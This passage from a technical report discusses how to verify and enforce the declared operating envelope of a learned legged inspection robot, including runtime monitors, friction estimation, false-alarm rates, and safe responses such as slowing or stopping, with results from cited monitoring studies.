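If the robot fails in 10% of conditions, 29 tests have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. At two minutes per test, that is about an hour of walking, plus the time to prepare the floors. If the robot fails in only 1% of conditions, the same chance requires 299 tests, so the reviewer should also aim some tests at likely weaknesses, such as the boundary between dry and damp concrete.

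A reviewer needs the right skills and access to check the declared envelope. EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts they should have independently assessed because they can't review them directly. A small factory would probably have to hire someone to do the check.

After a failed review, the developers know which tests the robot failed and can train specifically for them. If the vehicle's developers added many starts near the obstacle to training, repeating those 250 trials could show that they had fixed this weakness, but it would no longer be a surprise test. For that, the verification team would need new conditions that the developers hadn't seen.

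## Can the declared envelope be enforced while the robot is running?

The declared envelope can be only partly enforced while the robot is running. A shift supervisor can use the declaration to keep the inspection robot off oil and polished floors, but during a round the robot has to detect changes in conditions itself. It needs a runtime monitor, a component that checks while the system operates whether it is still within stated limits. Some limits are easy to check with a sensor, but for others the first sign of trouble may be the slip that the limit was meant to prevent.

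### What can the robot sense?

The table sorts some conditions by how a walking robot could check them. The sorting is an inference from the sensors such robots usually carry.

| How the robot can check | Conditions | When it has an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Temperature, payload, speed, position in the hall | Before the round, or almost at once |
| Estimation from its own motion | Friction, motor strength | After a few steps, sometimes only after a slip |
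| Not observable in time | A clear film of oil one step ahead, foot rubber about to tear | Too late to respond |

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on building monitors for learned components, similarly distinguishes data that a system can reliably observe from quantities it has to estimate. It also advises leaving unreliable data out of the monitor, even when they are available. In its example, the monitor for a camera-based neural network uses the weather and the time of day instead of the camera images, because the images might be what misleads the network.

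Friction is hard to measure because a foot that holds gives little information about it. Suppose a foot presses down on the floor with force $N$ and pushes sideways with force $T$. It holds as long as

$$\frac{T}{N} \le \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. While the foot holds, $T$ depends on how the robot walks and not on $\mu$. If steady walking needs a ratio of 0.25, the feet hold both on dry concrete with a friction of 0.6 and on an oily patch with a friction of 0.35, and the sensors give the same readings. The robot can conclude only that friction is at least 0.25. Then it turns sharply beside a press, which needs a ratio of 0.4. On dry concrete nothing happens. On the oil the foot slides, and only now do the readings differ.

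The robot could test the floor by standing on three legs and pushing sideways with the fourth. This takes time and tests only the spot under that foot. A camera might recognize a puddle, but a thin film of oil can look like damp concrete.

People have to enforce the limits that the robot can't check in time. They could mop around the presses before each round, route the robot away from them, and inspect the foot rubber every week. The declaration should name who does each task so that the limits are enforced.

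### Checking the declared limits

The simplest monitor compares measurements with the declared limits. For the inspection robot's payload, it could work like this:

1. Read the load sensor and convert the reading to kilograms.
2. Look up the limit for the current floor (4 kg if dry, 2 kg if damp).
3. Add the sensor's possible error to the reading and compare the total with the limit.
4. Treat a missing reading as outside the envelope.
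5. Trigger a response if the total exceeds the limit.

The second step requires knowing whether the floor is damp. If the robot has no sensor to detect this, the supervisor could enter the floor's condition before the round, but the entry would be wrong as soon as somebody spilled water.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies this kind of check to a self-parking car. Each condition has a unit and numeric limits. Moderate rain, for example, means 0.25 to 0.77 centimeters per hour, and visibility in meters determines the severity of fog. During operation, a program evaluates each condition at the current time and place and uses the conditions to calculate how much confidence to place in the car's object detector.

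They then refine the limits with a decision tree, a program that learns if-then rules from simulated runs. Some of the published rules contradict each other. For certain lighting, visibility and sun angles, one rule puts a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather outside the ODD because its speed exceeds 43.79 km/h, while another puts it inside because its speed exceeds 56.64 km/h and there is little rain. The first rule may be missing an upper speed limit. A person can find such an error by reading the rules, and a consistency check like VeriODD's could find it automatically, which is a good reason to prefer rules where possible.

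### Estimating what the sensors can't measure

For friction and motor strength, a monitor can try to recover the simulator parameter from the robot's motion. Domain randomization helps here, because the simulator knows which values it drew. The developers could build an estimator in four steps:

1. Simulate many walks with different friction and motor strength, and save the sensor readings along with the true values.
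2. Train a network to predict those values from about a second of readings.
3. Run the network on the robot, together with an estimate of its own error.
4. Compare the worst plausible value with the declared limit.

Suppose the developers measured a friction of 0.45 on damp concrete and planned the envelope around it. If the estimated friction is now 0.50, give or take 0.08, the best guess is acceptable, but the robot should still become more cautious because the low end of the estimate, 0.42, is below 0.45.

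Different conditions can produce the same motion. If $F$ is the force that the motors should deliver, $k$ the fraction they actually deliver and $m$ the total mass, the robot accelerates at

$$a = \frac{kF}{m}$$

A 12 kg robot whose motors have dropped to 80% of their strength accelerates at the same rate as a 15 kg robot with healthy motors. Weighing the payload before the round would show which case applies. No check that simple can distinguish low friction from high friction while the feet aren't slipping, so the estimator should report a lower bound on friction instead of a single number.

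An estimator is also limited by its training. If friction in training never fell below 0.3, the estimator may output 0.3 on a polished floor whose friction is 0.2. The developers could train it on a wider range than the policy, since it has to recognize floors the policy can't walk on. Even then it can be badly wrong, as in Dai and colleagues' experiments, where a monitor that relied on the estimated friction would have approved a slippery floor.

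### Detecting unfamiliar readings

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection doesn't need a list of conditions. The developers record readings from training and use them to build a model of what is normal. A monitor then scores each new reading by how unusual it is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It might therefore react to a soft mat even if the developers never considered soft mats.

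*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such alarms make a reinforcement learning policy safer. The policy controlled a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes under training conditions. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted it as a critical event if the box fell on the floor, or fell on the table from more than 10 cm.

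The study compared three detectors. One measures the distance between the current state and the nearest states in the training data, another predicts the next several states, and the third, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each detector's threshold let 99% of ordinary validation data pass.

All three detectors did well by the usual standard of machine learning, with an average AUROC of about 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen step from a changed environment higher than one from the original, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

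Haider and colleagues then asked whether the alarm came early enough to help. They replayed each critical episode and froze the arm at earlier and earlier moments until freezing prevented the drop. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came before the last moment when freezing would have worked.

| Change | Critical events in 100 episodes | Preventable by freezing | Caught in time by PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
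| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Box moving at 0.25 m/s | 68 | 27 | 29% |

PEDM averaged 65% across the five changes, and the other two detectors averaged 52% and 55%. The false-positive rates were between 81% and 85%. Many of these false alarms were raised when the box really had changed but the arm would still have handled it safely.

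The heavy box is the closest parallel to the oily floor. The detectors received only positions and motions, so extra weight had no effect on the readings until the gripper touched the box. PEDM did best because it models how the arm and box move, but it still missed more than half of the drops. The moving box poses a separate problem, because freezing the arm couldn't have prevented 41 of its 68 critical events even with a perfect alarm.

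*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023) argues that good OOD detection scores can give a false impression of safety. It recommends judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs rather than whether it recognizes unfamiliar inputs.

Randomization can also make the declared envelope harder to enforce, though this is an inference. The inspection robot trained on friction down to 0.3, so its training data should cover the way its feet slide on oil with a friction of 0.35. A detector built from that data should not flag the oil, even though the declaration excludes it. Wider randomization ranges increase the range of conditions the detector classifies as normal. The detector can help find conditions that nobody listed, but it can't enforce a declared limit that lies inside the trained region.

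### Three monitors for a landing camera

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put several monitors on the same system, a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, for example, with a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side.
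- The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these would have been extreme in the training data.
- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks inside the network after it has processed the image. It rejects the output if the internal values differ from those recorded during correct detections.

Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset for this task lay inside the ODD. Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. A robotics team could filter simulated episodes the same way only if it knew its declared envelope beforehand.

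The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The second and third columns of the table give shares of all test images, and the last column is derived from the published figures.

| Monitors in use | Errors that got through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
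| OMS | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stopped almost half of the errors. Different monitors caught largely different errors, which supports using several kinds. But they also rejected 41% of all images, most of which the network had handled correctly. Errors remained in 10.5% of the accepted images, compared with 12.0% if the same number had been rejected at random. A pilot could therefore trust an accepted result only slightly more than a result from the network without monitors.

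Dario and colleagues also corrupted the images with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness. The ODD monitor would not have helped, because the aircraft's position stayed the same. The OOD monitor caught every error under even the mildest noise, but it rejected 99.8% of the images, and the network had been right on two thirds of them. With medium frosted blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images and the OOD monitor missed most of those errors, apparently because the blur changed the four measured properties too little.

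They conclude that monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. ODD monitors have an advantage that these numbers don't measure, because engineers can verify and certify simple rules. For the inspection robot, an ODD monitor would apply a rule on payload. An OOD monitor would check for unfamiliar sensor readings, and an OMS monitor for unusual values inside the policy's network.

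### Learning a monitor from simulated failures

Engineers can also learn a monitor for a component whose inner workings they can't inspect. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) presents a framework for doing this. The monitor receives a sequence of observations and predicts whether the system is about to leave its ODD. The framework searches for cases the monitor gets wrong and uses them to improve it. Torfah and Seshia evaluated the framework on a case study in autonomous driving.

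They define an ODD as the conditions under which using the component doesn't endanger the system. This is a statement about performance, so it comes closer to a verified region than to a declared envelope. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates the formal version, which in words is

$$D = \{\sigma : \text{every run that produces } \sigma \text{ meets its requirements for the next } d \text{ steps}\}$$

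Here $\sigma$ is a sequence of observations and $d$ is the prediction horizon, the number of steps ahead the monitor must predict. The word "every" makes the definition strict. Steady walking produces the same readings on dry concrete and on oil. If the robot could fall on the oil within the next $d$ steps, those readings lie outside $D$, even when the robot is on concrete. A monitor that followed the definition exactly would raise an alarm on most good floors, so designers of real monitors tolerate some errors.

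The tutorial by Torfah and colleagues shows the process on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centerline of a runway:

1. They described the possible environments, including the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position.
2. They ran 500 simulations and checked whether the aircraft got within 2.5 meters of the centerline in 10 seconds and stayed there.
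3. They labeled each moment by whether the aircraft would mostly meet this requirement in a 10-step window beginning five steps later.
4. They trained a decision tree to predict the label from data available on board.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow confused the network. The aircraft still left the runway in many simulations, near markers where black skid marks covered the centerline. A second monitor also received information about skid marks. After 10 steps over them, it switched to a safe controller that steered the aircraft back to the center. It then returned control to the network. The monitor improved because it received another observation, which more training on the original data could not have supplied. Torfah and colleagues illustrate the second monitor with example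 runs, so it's unclear how often it raised false alarms.

Cluitmans's bachelor's thesis applied a variation of the framework to a simulated car that has to avoid a parked one. The car braked when the monitor predicted a collision. In simple scenarios there were very few collisions and the alarm rate was stable. In more complex ones the decision trees became oversensitive, and alarms were far more common than collisions.

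The inspection robot's developers could follow the same steps, with falls as the failures and randomized friction and payload as the environments. However, the simulator's errors would carry over to the monitor. If simulated feet slide less on damp concrete than real ones do, the monitor will learn to raise its alarm too late.

### A gate before the robot starts

Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, connect OOD detection to the randomization ranges themselves. Their method, UARL, trains several critics along with the policy. A critic is a network that predicts the total reward the policy will collect from a given situation. Training pushes the critics to be accurate on data from the current ranges and to disagree on data from slightly wider ones. If $Q_j$ is the prediction of critic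 $j$ and $\bar{Q}$ the average of all $N$ predictions, the disagreement is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(Q_j - \bar{Q}\right)^2$$

The developers then feed the critics a small set of data from the real system. High disagreement suggests that the real conditions lie outside the current ranges, so the program widens a range, continues training and checks again. It approves the policy once disagreement falls below a threshold.

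This experiment involved a physical robot, unlike the arm, runway and taxiing experiments. Danesh and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a safe default policy on an ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. They had trained a new policy with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body's mass. It walked stably in simulation, but the critics' disagreement on the real data exceeded the threshold, so the gate rejected it. The policy passed after they widened the range to 3 kg in either direction and trained it further. This was still narrower than the simulator's default of 5 kg, which engineers might otherwise have chosen. They widened the friction range in the same way.

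The robot then completed every 60-second walking trial on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, with a 3 kg payload. This is encouraging, particularly because the developers never tuned the policy on hardware. But they only tested the approved policy, so we can't tell from these trials whether the rejected one would have failed. The method also varies only one parameter at a time and depends on real data that represent the conditions of use.

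UARL tests whether a policy is ready before the robot is deployed, but it doesn't monitor the robot afterward. For the inspection robot, it could show that the payload range was too narrow for the factory, but it wouldn't detect a press that began to leak an hour after the robot started.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if ODD exits are rare. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the inspection robot leaves its declared envelope in 1 of every 1,000 minutes. The monitor detects 95% of these exits and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. In 100,000 minutes of walking there are 100 exits, of which it detects 95. The remaining 99,900 minutes produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

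$$\frac{95}{95+999} \approx 9\%$$

If the robot walks four hours a day, the supervisor gets two or three alarms a day, but only one every four or five days is real. Torfah and colleagues warn that people tend to disregard monitors that raise too many alarms. They recommend allowing both false alarms and missed dangers, but treating missed dangers as worse.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per minute is also hard to achieve. Haider and colleagues' thresholds let 99% of ordinary readings pass, so at 50 readings a second they would give the inspection robot a false alarm about every two seconds. If errors were independent, the monitor could misjudge only about one reading in 300,000 to meet the 1% target. Real errors come in clusters, which makes the target somewhat easier to meet. The developers could also require several unusual readings in a row before raising an alarm, but the robot might fall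 during the wait.

They could also require alarms from two monitors. If both had the rates above and their errors were independent, about 90% of the alarms raised by both would be real, but the pair would detect 90% of exits instead of 95%. Their errors would not be independent if both monitors read the same joint sensors. Dario and colleagues instead rejected an image whenever any monitor flagged it, so their false rejections added up.

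### Slowing, switching and stopping

False alarms matter less if the response is cheap. The robot has at least four options.

Refusing to start is the safest way to enforce the envelope, because the robot is still at its charging station. This works for any condition the robot can check beforehand, such as payload, joint calibration and temperature.

Slowing down reduces the sideways forces on the robot's feet and gives the monitor more time to react. It has little downside, so the robot can slow down even on weak evidence that it is leaving the envelope, such as a friction estimate close to the limit. Developers have to test the slow gait too, because the policy may have been trained mostly at higher speeds.

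**Switching controllers** means changing to a different gait. Torfah and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor chooses between an advanced controller and a simpler, verified one. For the inspection robot, the simpler one might take short steps and keep three feet on the floor. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the choice to a group of learned controllers. In a *Poster Abstract* on the same work, they argue that the monitor should pick whichever controller suits the current conditions, because averaging the controllers' outputs or letting them vote dilutes their individual strengths. Each controller would then need its own verified region.

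**Stopping** sounds like the safe default, but a legged robot can fall because it stops. If it freezes in the middle of a stride with two feet in the air, it may tip over. Braking also needs friction. To stop from speed $v$ within distance $s$, the robot needs a friction coefficient of at least

$$\mu = \frac{v^2}{2gs}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 0.8 m/s, stopping within 10 cm needs about 0.33, which a polished floor with a friction of 0.2 can't supply. Stopping within 30 cm needs only 0.11. The robot should therefore put all its feet down and slow over several steps.

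After that, the robot can stand, lie down or walk back. If the floor behind it was good a moment ago, walking back a few steps may be safer than lying down on the spot. The right choice depends on where the robot is, so the developers could mark places on the map where it must not stop, such as forklift crossings and emergency exits.

### Which exit calls for which response?

A robot can leave the declared envelope without leaving the trained region, and vice versa. The responses in the table are suggestions inferred from the definitions, not rules from a standard.

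| Situation | Example for the inspection robot | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the declared envelope, inside the trained region | 3 kg payload on damp concrete | Refuse to start, or end the round safely |
| Inside the declared envelope, outside the trained region | Worn foot rubber that hasn't reached the wear mark | Continue if tests covered it, and record the event |
| Outside both | Polished floor with a friction of 0.2 | Slow down gently and retreat or stop |
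| Inside both, but the feet are slipping | 2 kg payload on damp concrete | Slow down or switch gait, and stop if the slipping continues |

An exit from the declared envelope should always trigger a response, even if the robot is walking well, much as level 3 and 4 vehicle features must respond to an ODD exit. The developers have told people not to use the robot there, and they may know of a danger the robot can't sense. For example, a robot carrying 3 kg on damp concrete might walk normally until its first sharp turn.

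Leaving the trained region is weaker evidence of danger than leaving the declared envelope. If the developers declared only conditions that passed their tests, then rubber that hasn't worn past the wear mark has passed, and stopping for it would make the robot less useful without making it safer. But an out-of-distribution alarm inside the declared envelope can also come from something that neither the declaration nor the tests covered, such as a new floor coating. If the robot can't match the alarm to a tested condition, it should slow down and alert the supervisor.

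The robot should respond to a slip wherever it happens, because a policy can fail even in conditions it was trained and tested in. The robot should also save the readings from before the slip. If slips keep occurring on damp concrete with a permitted load, the declared limit is wrong, and no monitor can correct that on its own.

### Retraining the policy can weaken the monitor

A safety monitor's test results apply only to the policy it was tested with. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* reports a simulated driving study with a learned controller and a separate monitor that could trigger emergency action. In that study, improving the controller could make the monitor less effective.

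Suppose, for example, that the inspection robot gets into 100 dangerous situations a year and the monitor catches 90 of them. Retraining eliminates 80 of those 90 but none of the 10 that the monitor misses. The robot is now much safer, with 20 dangerous situations a year instead of 100, but the monitor catches only half of them. If the developers still assumed that it caught 90%, they would expect it to miss two a year when it actually misses 10. The record for each policy version should therefore include the monitor's version and thresholds, along with the results of new tests of the policy and monitor together.
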